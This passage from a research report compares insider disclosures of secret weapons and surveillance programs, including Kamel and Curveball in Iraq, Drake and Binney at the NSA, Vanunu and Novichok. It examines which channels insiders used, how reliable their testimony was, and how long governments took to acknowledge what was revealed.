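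Iran is harder to fit into this argument. American intelligence agencies concluded in a 2007 estimate that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003, three years before the UN imposed any sanctions. They attributed the halt mainly to the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's nuclear work. But American troops had just invaded neighbouring Iraq, and Iran may have feared that it would be next. Iran also kept the plants that the exiles had exposed, which it could defend as civilian, and gave up work that would have been much harder to explain if inspectors had found it. Exposure can therefore change a government's behaviour before anyone punishes it, provided the government expects that it might be punished.

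Even a successful enforcer may have to act more than once. US protests in the 1970s won promises from Taiwan that lasted less than a decade, and in 1988 the United States also removed Taiwan's means of breaking them.

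## Why was one Iraqi defector misread and another wrongly believed?

Inspectors confirmed the Iranian exiles' tip by going to Natanz, so it hardly mattered who had supplied it. In Iraq, governments relied more on their opinions of witnesses, and the United States misjudged two. General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, said in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He was essentially right, but American officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was still armed. The US government believed Curveball, the engineer who made up the mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and used his account to argue for invading Iraq in 2003.

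### What inspectors knew before Kamel left

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA checked the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest.

Iraq claimed for years that its biological program had consisted of ten people doing defensive research. Early in 1995 UNSCOM produced evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use, according to *Case Study*, a chapter in the 2005 report of the presidential WMD Commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing germ-warfare agents in bulk but still denied putting them into weapons.

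Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had headed the state corporation that developed and made the banned weapons. He left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq had been threatening to stop cooperating at the end of the month unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Within a week it dropped the threat and invited UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad. On 17 August officials told him that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germ agents.

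Three days later Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had still not given him a single document. As his team prepared to leave, an Iraqi general suggested stopping on the way to the airfield at a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes containing more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear program. Cockburn (1995), in *Iraq's germ war secrets found at farm*, put the number at 147 boxes.

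Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding information from his own government, but also admitted that in 1991 a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites to pack up their important papers for the security services. In May 1996 Iraq conceded that the boxes held only part of what it had concealed, and said the rest had been burnt days before the visit to the farm, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry.

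Kamel's defection led Iraq to hand over the boxes before the inspectors had spoken to him, presumably because Saddam expected him to tell them everything. His defection saved UNSCOM a great deal of time, but the inspectors had forced Iraq to admit the core of the biological program before he left.

### The interview in Amman

Ekéus and two colleagues questioned Kamel for about three hours on the evening of 22 August. When they asked about germ weapons, he said that "nothing remained", according to the *Note for the File*, UNSCOM's record of the meeting. He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, and summed up, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

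He did not say that Iraq had given up its ambitions. It had kept blueprints and moulds for missiles and had nuclear designs on microfiche. It had also hidden two missile launchers, which he called the first step towards resuming production.

The inspectors could check Kamel's statements against what they knew. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA showed him a document the agency had received by fax and thought was forged, and Kamel agreed. When Zifferero connected the document to Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq, Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar". Hamza later told Western officials that Iraq's weapons programs were still active.

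There were good reasons to doubt Kamel too. He had helped run the programs that Iraq concealed, and he denied that Iraq had begun a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, though Iraq had just admitted it. But he also said he meant to work against Saddam's government, and claiming that Iraq was still armed would have served that purpose better. This made his statement that Iraq had disarmed more credible, although the statement also let him take credit for the disarmament.

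British intelligence took Kamel seriously. The Iraq Inquiry found that, two days after the interview, the Joint Intelligence Committee recorded his claim that no chemical stockpiles remained and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a significant hidden stockpile. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and its biological weapons at about the same time. Saddam had ordered Kamel to destroy the biological agents.

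### Half of his testimony

The public learned about the chicken farm in 1995 but did not learn for more than seven years that Kamel had said the weapons were gone. Barry's *The Defector's Secrets*, a *Newsweek* article published shortly before the invasion, reported that Kamel had told the CIA and British intelligence as well as the UN. It also said inspectors had kept quiet because they hoped to bluff Saddam into revealing more. A CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. UNSCOM's note confirms what Kamel told the inspectors, but not what he told the CIA.

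In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, and named Kamel among his sources, according to the news report *Cheney Says Peril of a Nuclear Iraq Justifies an Attack*. He also said that in the spring of 1995 inspectors had been about to declare the chemical and missile programs shut down when Kamel defected, as quoted in *Contempt for the Troops and You Too*. That was roughly fair, since UNSCOM had reported in June 1995 that most of the work on both was done. Cheney used this history to argue that new inspections might give "false comfort".

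Kamel knew nothing about events after August 1995, so his statement could not prove that Iraq was unarmed in 2002, and his defection could not show that Iraq "now" had weapons. FAIR, a media watchdog, pointed out that reporters and commentators had also cited his defection for years without mentioning his claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

Kamel could not correct those who misread him because he had been killed. In February 1996 he returned to Iraq after Saddam's intermediaries assured him of forgiveness. Officials ordered his wife to divorce him, and on 23 February gunmen killed him and his brother in Baghdad. Some accounts blame Saddam's security forces, but his widow has said that his own clan demanded the right to avenge the disgrace and that Saddam agreed.

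### Curveball's laboratories

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed its reports to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The DIA code-named him Curveball and, between January 2000 and September 2001, sent out almost 100 reports based on his statements.

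He said Iraq had put its germ production on vehicles to evade inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he described seven production units, three of which had begun making agents, and named six locations. He also claimed he was present in 1998 when an accident at one of them killed twelve workers.

It is uncertain how much Curveball claimed to have seen. Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that he never said he had made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, which is hard to reconcile with the accident story. The BND refused to give the CIA its interview transcripts before the war, so the CIA could not check whether anyone had exaggerated his account as it was passed on.

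The BND also refused to let American analysts question Curveball, saying that he would not talk to Americans and spoke no English. It allowed one meeting, in May 2000, so that an American could check him for signs of exposure to a germ agent or vaccination against one. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover.

The DIA did not try to check whether Curveball was who he said he was or could have known what he described. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for judging his reports. CIA analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible, but they could judge only whether his story made sense, and as a chemical engineer he was able to invent one that did.

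In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The change rested largely on Curveball, though the new estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had provided one report each on mobile laboratories. The DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report, and another took back his story in 2003. Curveball also influenced the agencies' view of chemical weapons. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* said much of their confidence about those weapons came from their confidence about biological ones.

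### Warnings before the speech

By 2001 two foreign services had seen in satellite pictures that a wall blocked the route Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

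That autumn Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, asked a BND representative over lunch for access to Curveball. The representative replied that it would be a waste of time because Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. He added that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

At a CIA meeting on 19 December, one of Drumheller's senior officers argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that Curveball had become less helpful since Germany let him stay. The CIA's leading analyst on Iraqi germ weapons defended him. According to a participant quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, she said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the officer shouted back that Curveball had got them there too.

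The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst. One reason he gave in his summary was that American contractors had reproduced Curveball's design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet program, later investigated this claim and found that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

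On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information and that he was "problematical" as a source. The next day President George W. Bush cited "three Iraqi defectors" on the mobile laboratories in his State of the Union address. On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the laboratories to the UN Security Council. Powell and his staff had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told him about the doubts over Curveball.

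Drumheller said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and deputy director, John McLaughlin, but both denied it. McLaughlin (2005) argued that if a German official had called the source a possible fabricator, Drumheller's division should have put out a formal notice at once. The commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but thought officers had softened them in writing them down or passing them up.

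### How the story collapsed

In the spring of 2003, American-led forces found two trailers in Iraq, and Curveball said parts of them resembled the laboratories he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen. Investigators also found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the mobile program began, and that he was abroad during the supposed 1998 accident.

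The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. Some managers had been reluctant to disown him earlier, partly because analysts in Iraq were still investigating and partly, according to CIA analysts, because of how it would look to the agency's leaders and the White House.

In 2011 he admitted he had invented the story and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam. The CIA had suspected he wanted permanent asylum. He lost interest after Germany gave him residency, which fits the CIA's explanation better, though he may have had both motives.

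### Evidence, belief and policy

| | Hussein Kamel | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ran the weapons programs | Out of the job before most of the events he described |
| Documents | Iraq released a huge archive after he left | None from the alleged program |
| Motive | Opposed Saddam | Asylum, and by his own account Saddam's overthrow |
| Independent questioning | UN inspectors, within about two weeks | One brief American meeting before 2004 |
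| Fit with what American officials believed | Concealment fitted, destruction did not | Fitted closely |

Kamel was the better witness in almost every respect, yet Curveball had more influence on what American officials said about Iraq's weapons in 2002. The last row explains much of this. American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and were determined not to let Iraq fool them again. The commission concluded that a reasonable suspicion had become a presumption, so analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. When searches found no mobile laboratories, a CIA memorandum cited this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

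It is harder to say how much the Bush administration's wish to remove Saddam affected the analysts. The commission found no evidence that political pressure changed their judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the commission had not properly investigated whether excessive White House pressure had caused the problem. But analysts had accepted Curveball in early 2000, a year before Bush took office, so pressure for war cannot explain why they first believed him.

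A purely political explanation does not fit Germany well. Its government opposed the war, but the BND continued to support Curveball officially and agreed that the Americans could use his claims publicly if they protected his identity. Joschka Fischer, then foreign minister, told Kundnani (2011) that Germany had always said Curveball might be lying or telling the truth. German ministers did not want to withhold a possible warning from an ally, but they also did not want to help it turn unproven claims into propaganda.

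Policy goals explain more of what happened from 2002 onwards. Officials who wanted to make a public case for war had little reason to cite Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons or to raise doubts about Curveball. By then, whether a defector's statement supported that case mattered at least as much as the evidence behind it.

### Why the inspectors judged better

UN inspectors, whom Iraq had deceived more often than anyone else, did not simply believe Kamel either, and their October 1995 report showed why. Iraq had declared 89 missiles destroyed in 1991 but had destroyed only 83, inflating the number to hide its production of missile engines. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq Is Still a Threat, U.N. Says* quotes one inspector as saying, "We have to assume the worst."

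Unlike the American analysts who relied on Curveball, the inspectors had questioned their witness themselves. They could also compare his answers with Iraqi records, visit sites and demand explanations from officials. When they found evidence in the new documents of more advanced work on the nerve agent VX, they confronted Iraq, which admitted it. They told the Security Council that they could not rule out remaining stocks of VX, a weaker claim than saying Iraq had them.

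The IAEA was similarly careful with documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. American agencies obtained copies in October 2002 but did not examine them properly for months. The IAEA immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

The inspectors' suspicions also misled them. In 1996 UNSCOM thought Iraq might still be hiding complete Scud missiles, so it sent a team to interview the Iraqi officials it thought were involved. Kamel had said that no complete Scuds were left, and searchers found none after the 2003 invasion.

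## Did the channel of disclosure shape how it was received?

Few insiders besides Hussein Kamel spoke to anyone with the power to inspect the sites they described. The choice of channel mainly affected who decided whether the public would learn the facts. Whether the program stopped depended more on what powerful governments wanted, and the insider's safety depended largely on getting out of the country and staying out.

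### What each recipient can do

Official watchdogs have the best access to secret information. In the United States, each large government department has an inspector general, who can read classified papers and question staff, and the congressional intelligence committees also control budgets. But an inspector general can only recommend changes and usually cannot publish secret findings. The complainant's name is also held by the same government that might punish them.

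Newspapers can publish within days, and a domestic newspaper's readers include voters, judges and members of parliament. Newspapers have no right to inspect anything, so they check a story using documents, outside experts and the reactions of officials. They can refuse to name a source, but police can reach a domestic newspaper's staff and files. Germany imprisoned Kreiser's editor, and Russian security officers demanded two magazines' notes on the chemist Vladimir Uglev.

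Governments find it harder to silence foreign newspapers than domestic ones, which is why Vanunu went to *The Sunday Times* in Britain. But the paper could not protect him from Mossad, and its British readers could not vote in Israeli elections.

Foreign governments can check a story against satellite pictures, intercepted messages and other informants. They can also give the source asylum and threaten the offending state with sanctions. But they then control the information, and may keep it secret for years or, as with Curveball, use it publicly without checking it properly.

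Campaign and opposition groups can publish and lobby, but they have few ways to check technical claims or protect anyone. Bellona publicised Nikitin's case but could not keep him out of jail. The Iranian exiles were better at concealing their source, whom nobody has publicly identified.

### Binney, Drake and the official route

None of the eleven insiders in the table of cases went first to an official watchdog. The best-known people who did came from the NSA, a decade before Snowden.

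William Binney, a mathematician who spent more than thirty years at the NSA, helped develop ThinThread, which sifted intercepted communications and hid the names of Americans unless analysts had grounds to identify them. His colleague Edward Loomis said in PBS Frontline's *The Frontline Interview* that they had it working at several field sites by November 2000. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that cost more than $1 billion. When Trailblazer's critics took their case to congressional staff in 2000, Hayden told the whole workforce that he could not tolerate such actions, according to FedScoop's *NSA leak probe ‘heavy handed,’ says Hayden*.

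Binney, Loomis and their colleague J. Kirk Wiebe retired in October 2001. They feared that the agency was turning their technology on Americans, and they tried without success to get the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks to hear them, as Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11* recounts. In September 2002 they and Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, filed a complaint with the Defense Department's inspector general alleging fraud, waste and abuse in the Trailblazer program.

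Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, told Democracy Now! that he was the unnamed official in the complaint. He was still at the agency, so he had more to lose than the retired men. He had already gone to his boss, who sent him to the NSA's inspector general, and he testified to Congress in 2001 and 2002. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaks and the Law* (2011), he thought none of this had any effect.

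The complaint did lead to an audit, which took more than two years. In the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), the auditors noted that many interviewees had asked not to be identified because they feared reprisals from management. The auditors found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and might end up with a less capable system that took longer to build and cost much more. NSA managers rejected two of the recommendations, accepted four only in part, and complained that the draft contained wrong or misleading information.

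The agency had abandoned Trailblazer by 2006, but it is unclear how much the audit contributed. The public could not read the audit until June 2011, almost nine years after the complaint, when the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight obtained a heavily redacted copy and published *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*.

By then Drake had also tried the press. From late 2005 he exchanged encrypted emails with Siobhan Gorman of *The Baltimore Sun*, the paper that had carried Mirzayanov's story in 1992. In 2006 and 2007 she published a series on the NSA's mismanagement, citing several sources without naming Drake.

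Meanwhile the FBI was looking for whoever had told *The New York Times* about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. One morning in July 2007, armed agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark. Binney was in the shower when an agent pointed a gun at him. None of the four had been a source for the *Times* story, and prosecutors never charged them. But an undated draft indictment alleged that they had worked with Drake to leak secrets to Gorman, according to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration’s War on Leaks*.

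The FBI searched Drake's house that November. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts: five under the Espionage Act for keeping national defence documents, four for lying to the FBI and one for obstructing justice. He faced up to 35 years in prison. FAS's *Former Official Indicted for Mishandling Classified Info* pointed out that he was not charged with disclosing anything.

The government accused Drake of knowingly breaking the rules and then covering it up. According to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Charged with Illegally Retaining Classified Information* (2010), he had pasted classified material into documents without its secrecy markings, emailed some of it to the reporter and later shredded papers. He had also signed statements accepting that the NSA must review anything he meant to make public. Drake denied all the charges. His lawyers said he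 had given Gorman two documents that he believed were unclassified.

According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the Espionage Act counts concerned papers related to his help with the inspector general's audit. Going through the official channel had therefore left him with material that prosecutors could use against him.

The case against Drake weakened before trial. In March 2011 his lawyers produced a document stamped "unclassified" that the indictment had described as classified. The prosecutor argued that it still related to national defence, and Judge Richard Bennett let the count stand. Later rulings limited prosecutors' ability to replace secret evidence with harmless summaries. The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* reported that prosecutors withdrew the evidence for several central charges rather than reveal details of an NSA program.

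On 9 June, four days before the trial, the two sides agreed a deal. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of an NSA computer, and prosecutors dropped all ten original charges. He got a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said that such cases required a balance between punishing lawbreakers and protecting sensitive information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Drake takes plea deal in leak case*. The government's wish to protect a secret explains much of the case's collapse, so the deal does not show that every allegation was false. But the case was also weaker because it depended on a document marked "unclassified".

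At the sentencing, the prosecutor asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other employees. Bennett refused. He said the prosecution had already devastated Drake financially, and he called the two and a half years between the search and the indictment "unconscionable", according to Aftergood's *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011). Drake had resigned from the NSA under pressure in 2008 and by then was working in an Apple shop.

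Hayden, who had left the agency before the *Sun*'s stories appeared, also thought the prosecution excessive. He told FedScoop that the argument over Trailblazer was "a dispute about technology" and that both the critics and the Justice Department had turned it into something else. He thought the leak warranted administrative measures, such as revoking clearances. Jesselyn Radack, one of Drake's lawyers, replied that those measures would still have ended the critics' careers, but more quietly.

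Accounts differ on whether the inspector general's office kept Drake's identity confidential. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) reports that John Crane, a former senior official there, alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, destroyed evidence and lied to the judge. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated and found no evidence that the office had improperly destroyed documents from the audit. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, accepted that finding and closed the case in 2018, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018). Crane rejects the outcome. The charges referred for investigation concerned obstruction and false statements about the documents, so the ruling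 does not appear to have settled who gave prosecutors Drake's name.

The government could say that it prosecuted Drake for what he did after he went outside official channels, but that would not justify how it treated the four people who signed the complaint. Investigators had some reason to suspect known critics of the NSA, but this means the four became suspects because they had made a formal complaint.

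### The cases by channel

The table adds the NSA complainants to the eleven earlier cases. "Visible result" means the first important change that outsiders could see, or the lack of one.

| Insider | First channel | Evidence | Visible result | What happened to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binney and Drake | Official watchdog | Testimony, internal papers | Audit public after almost nine years | Homes searched; Drake prosecuted |
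| Kreiser | Domestic press | Written account | None | Convicted; fled |
| Mirzayanov | Domestic press, with an American paper | Testimony without formulas | Publicity in days; treaty lists changed after 27 years | Jailed twice; charges dropped |
| Vanunu | Foreign press | Photographs, testimony | Worldwide publicity; Israeli policy unchanged | Abducted; 18-year sentence |
| Snowden | Foreign and domestic press | Documents | Official confirmation in about a day; new law in two years | Charged; in exile |
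| Chang | Foreign government | Photographed documents, testimony | Program closed about a year after he left | Resettled |
| Pasechnik | Foreign government | Testimony | Russian admission after about two and a half years | Resettled |
| Alibek | Foreign government | Testimony | Little until he published his own account | Resettled |
| Kamel | Foreign government, then UN inspectors | Testimony | Iraqi archive released in two weeks | Killed after returning home |
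| Curveball | Foreign government | False testimony | Used to argue for war after three years | Residence in Germany |
| Nikitin | Campaign group | Written analysis | Copies of the report seized | Jailed; acquitted |
| Unknown source on Iran | Opposition group | Locations of sites | Inspectors' visit after six months | Never identified |

All five people who went to foreign governments were safe while they stayed abroad. The governments that received them told the public little, and Kamel's statement that Iraq had disarmed stayed secret for years. Secrecy did not always make the information less useful, since Washington used Chang's evidence to close a weapons program with very little public discussion.

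All four insiders who went to the press first faced criminal charges. Three of them got worldwide attention almost at once, but only Snowden's disclosures led to a change in the law within a few years.

The table probably makes going to the press look more dangerous than it is, because newspaper sources who stay anonymous never appear in it. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, has said he was a source for the *Times* story on wiretapping. Smithsonian magazine reports that the department investigated for five years and then suspended the case. The official route may also look worse than it is, because historians would be unlikely to hear of a case in which an inspector general fixed a problem in a secret program and protected the complainant.

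### Was the channel the cause?

Insiders did not choose their channels at random. Snowden had thousands of documents that a newspaper could print, while Pasechnik mostly had knowledge that intelligence officers could use. Chang did not really choose, because the CIA approached him. Insiders also dealt with different courts and foreign governments, and any of these differences might explain the pattern in the table. The best available test is to compare insiders who used different channels but whose circumstances were otherwise mostly similar.

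Drake and Snowden both exposed the NSA and faced charges under the same law. Drake's complaint led to a secret audit, while Snowden's documents forced a public admission. According to The Intercept, Snowden said he had Drake's treatment in mind when he went to journalists. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton insisted that officials would have listened to Snowden if he had used the proper channels.

But the two men differed in more than their channel. The 2002 complaint was mainly about a wasteful contract, whereas Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly everyone's calls. He also had a court order that officials could not deny and that lawyers could use to sue. *USA Today*'s 2006 story on the same phone program had no such document. The documents therefore seem to explain at least as much of Snowden's effect as his decision to go to newspapers. The public mood had probably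 changed too, since the earlier story appeared less than five years after September 11.

Mirzayanov and Pasechnik are a closer match. Both were scientists in secret weapons programs run from Moscow, both relied mainly on testimony, and they came forward within three years of each other. Pasechnik was given shelter, his account was kept quiet, and Western experts later visited Soviet laboratories. Mirzayanov's account was publicized, but he was jailed and no inspectors came. However, Pasechnik was also more senior, and he accused Moscow of breaking a treaty already in force, whereas states had not yet signed the treaty that would ban the work of Mirzayanov's institute.

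An even closer comparison comes from within the Novichok program. A Russian scientist reportedly gave the German government a sample in the 1990s, and the public heard nothing of it until 2018. The program, the decade and the Western interest in good relations with Moscow were much the same in both cases, so the channel probably does explain the difference in publicity. But neither disclosure got the agents onto the treaty's lists, so the effect on the weapons was the same.

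A simple comparison of Vanunu and Chang could overstate how much the channel mattered. Both worked on nuclear programs in countries that depended on American support, both took photographs, and they made their disclosures less than two years apart. Israel kept its weapons after Vanunu went to a newspaper, while Taiwan lost its program after Chang went to the CIA. But Washington had long tolerated Israel's arsenal and had decided in 1987, before Chang left, to end Taiwan's program. Vanunu's films might well have changed nothing even if he had taken them to the CIA. Chang's reports may have influenced the 1987 decision, so the channel could still have mattered in his case.

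The insiders' safety is easier to explain, because it seems to have depended on having a state willing to shelter them. Kreiser and his editor received the same sentence for the same article, but only the editor, who stayed in Germany, went to prison for it. Snowden also used the press and has avoided prison by staying in Moscow. Kamel lost the protection of a foreign government when he went home. Leaving Israel didn't keep Vanunu safe, since no government was protecting him in London. Foreign governments usually offer their own informants shelter, which newspapers can't provide.

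Twelve cases are too few to separate these influences statistically. Suppose that, besides the five channels, only four other things mattered, each with two possible values: whether the insider had documents, lived in a democracy, left the country, and had a powerful state willing to act. That would give

5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations

and at least 68 of them would have no case at all. Counting successes by channel therefore cannot show which channel works best.

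Records of why people acted are more useful than the counts. Christopher Davis, who helped debrief Pasechnik, described the public silence about Pasechnik's evidence as deliberate. His account supports the narrow conclusion that an insider who informs a foreign government lets that government decide whether to publicize the information, and it will do so according to its own interests.

Nobody in the table went first to an international inspectorate, the channel that matters most for a treaty on AI, so we can learn very little about that channel from these cases. Kamel came closest, but he was already under Jordan's protection when the inspectors questioned him.

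## How long did governments take to acknowledge what insiders revealed?

The United States acknowledged the phone-records program about a day after *The Guardian* described it. Israel has said nothing about Vanunu's evidence for forty years. The median delay across the eight measurable cases is a little over four years. Without the two governments that have never acknowledged anything, it is about a year and a half.

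### Measuring the delay

This section measures the delay from two starting points. The first is when the insider told anyone outside the program, whether a reporter or a foreign intelligence officer, and the second is when the information became public. Both delays end when the responsible government, or its successor, officially acknowledges the program. Private admissions to diplomats or inspectors do not count as acknowledgment, and neither do prosecutions.

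Four of the twelve cases have no delay to measure. The laboratories Curveball described did not exist, and Yeltsin had admitted the Soviet program before Alibek left Russia. Much of what Nikitin wrote was already public, and Binney and Drake complained about how the NSA ran a contract.

| Case | First disclosure | First publication | Acknowledgment | Delay from first disclosure | Delay from publication |
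|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (Kamel) | 8 August 1995 | 2003 | By 11 October 1995 | At most 64 days | Acknowledged first |
| NSA phone records (Snowden) | By February 2013 | 5 June 2013 | 6 June 2013 | About 4 months | 1 day |
| Iran (Natanz and Arak) | Unknown | 14 August 2002 | 14 December 2002 | At least 4 months | 4 months |
| Soviet germ weapons (Pasechnik) | Late October 1989 | January 1993 | Spring 1992 | About 2½ years | Acknowledged first |
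| German air force (Kreiser) | By March 1929 | 12 March 1929 | March 1935 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Taiwan (Chang) | 1984 | By March 1988 | 2000 (uncertain) | About 16 years | About 12 years |
| Novichok (Mirzayanov) | 15 September 1992 | 16 September 1992 | None | More than 34 years | More than 34 years |
| Israel (Vanunu) | Mid-1986 | 5 October 1986 | None | More than 40 years | More than 40 years |

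Some of these dates are less certain than they look. In a closed meeting on 17 August 1995, nine days after Kamel reached Amman, Iraq told inspectors that it had filled bombs and warheads with germ agents. The United Nations report describing the admission came out on 11 October, so the table uses that date as the latest possible one.

Iran acknowledged its sites in stages. VOA reported that the foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, said on 14 December 2002 that both were meant to help meet the country's electricity needs. It did not report him saying that Natanz would enrich uranium. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation confirmed plans for an enrichment plant in the area on 10 February 2003, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Insists Iran Poses Gathering Nuclear Proliferation Threat* (2003). Iran took 122 days from the exiles' press conference to admit that the sites were nuclear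 and 180 days to admit to its enrichment plans.

Taiwan's case has no clear end date. Its government denied the weapons program in 1988. The table uses 2000, when Hau Pei-tsun, the general who had ordered the work, said publicly that the military's scientists had simulated nuclear tests. He had left office by then, so his statement would not count under a strict reading of the definition. If a serving official acknowledged the program earlier, the delay would be shorter.

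The Jerusalem Post wrote on 25 November 2026 that Israel had never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that in a July speech Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu referred to a "textile factory" meeting with the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. An Israeli official had called Dimona a textile factory in 1960, when American diplomats spotted it from a helicopter. Most listeners understand the joke, but it does not amount to acknowledgment.

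Russia goes further and denies the program. In March 2018, according to Good Morning America, a deputy foreign minister said that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had run a program "under the name 'Novichok'". His statement could be literally true, since Mirzayanov's side gave the program's code name as Foliant. Two months later, according to TASS, the foreign ministry claimed that Mirzayanov had no real knowledge of developing such chemicals and had taken the formula from an American institute's data. The Russian Federation (2022) called it "absurd" to associate the poison only with Russia and the Soviet Union.

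Implied admissions came much sooner. Thirty-five days after Vanunu's story appeared, Israel announced that it was holding him. Russian agents arrested Mirzayanov 36 days after the *Baltimore Sun* published his story, and German prosecutors opened their case about five months after Kreiser's article. If arrests counted as acknowledgment, the two longest delays in the table would be among the shortest. But Israel and Russia have been able to maintain their positions ever since.

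### Unfinished cases

Israel and Russia have still not acknowledged what insiders revealed, after 40 and 34 years respectively. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the final delay is unknown but must be longer than the time elapsed so far. Leaving these two cases out makes governments look more forthcoming than they are.

Entering the two cases as exactly 40 and 34 years would also be wrong, because it would treat both governments as having confessed today. An average therefore cannot be calculated. The median can, because these two delays are already longer than all the others and will stay at the top of the order whatever happens. With eight cases, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth delays, which are Pasechnik's and Kreiser's:

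(2.5 years + 6 years) ÷ 2 = 4.25 years

Without Israel and Russia, six cases remain, and the median lies halfway between the third and fourth:

(4 months + 30 months) ÷ 2 = 17 months

The uncertain Taiwanese date does not affect the first figure if the true date is later than 1990. Iran's date might affect it, because the first disclosure could have come well before the press conference. A program exposed only last year and not yet acknowledged would be harder to handle, because nobody could yet rank its delay among the others. The usual method is to count such a case as awaiting acknowledgment for as long as it has been observed, then remove it from the count.

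Even the longer median is probably too short, because the table would leave out any case where the government never admitted the program and outsiders never believed the insider.

### Where the clock starts

In some cases, the length of the delay depends heavily on the start date. Snowden's one day becomes about four months if counted from when he approached Laura Poitras, although nobody was asking the US government to respond during those months. For the Soviet program, the delay is two and a half years from Pasechnik's defection but more than twelve from October 1979, when an émigré newspaper first reported the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

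Five weeks before Kamel left Iraq, the government admitted that it had produced germ agents. Five days before inspectors interviewed him, it also admitted that it had filled weapons with them. He therefore deserves only part of the credit for the short delay.

If we count from publication, Kamel and Pasechnik drop out, because the public learned of their evidence only after the acknowledgments. The median for the other six cases is about nine years, or a little over three without Israel and Russia. The median is longer despite the later start because the two excluded cases were fairly quick. The nine-year figure also depends on the doubtful Taiwanese date, so the safest conclusion is that acknowledgment typically takes years, whichever starting point we use.

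### Why some governments spoke sooner

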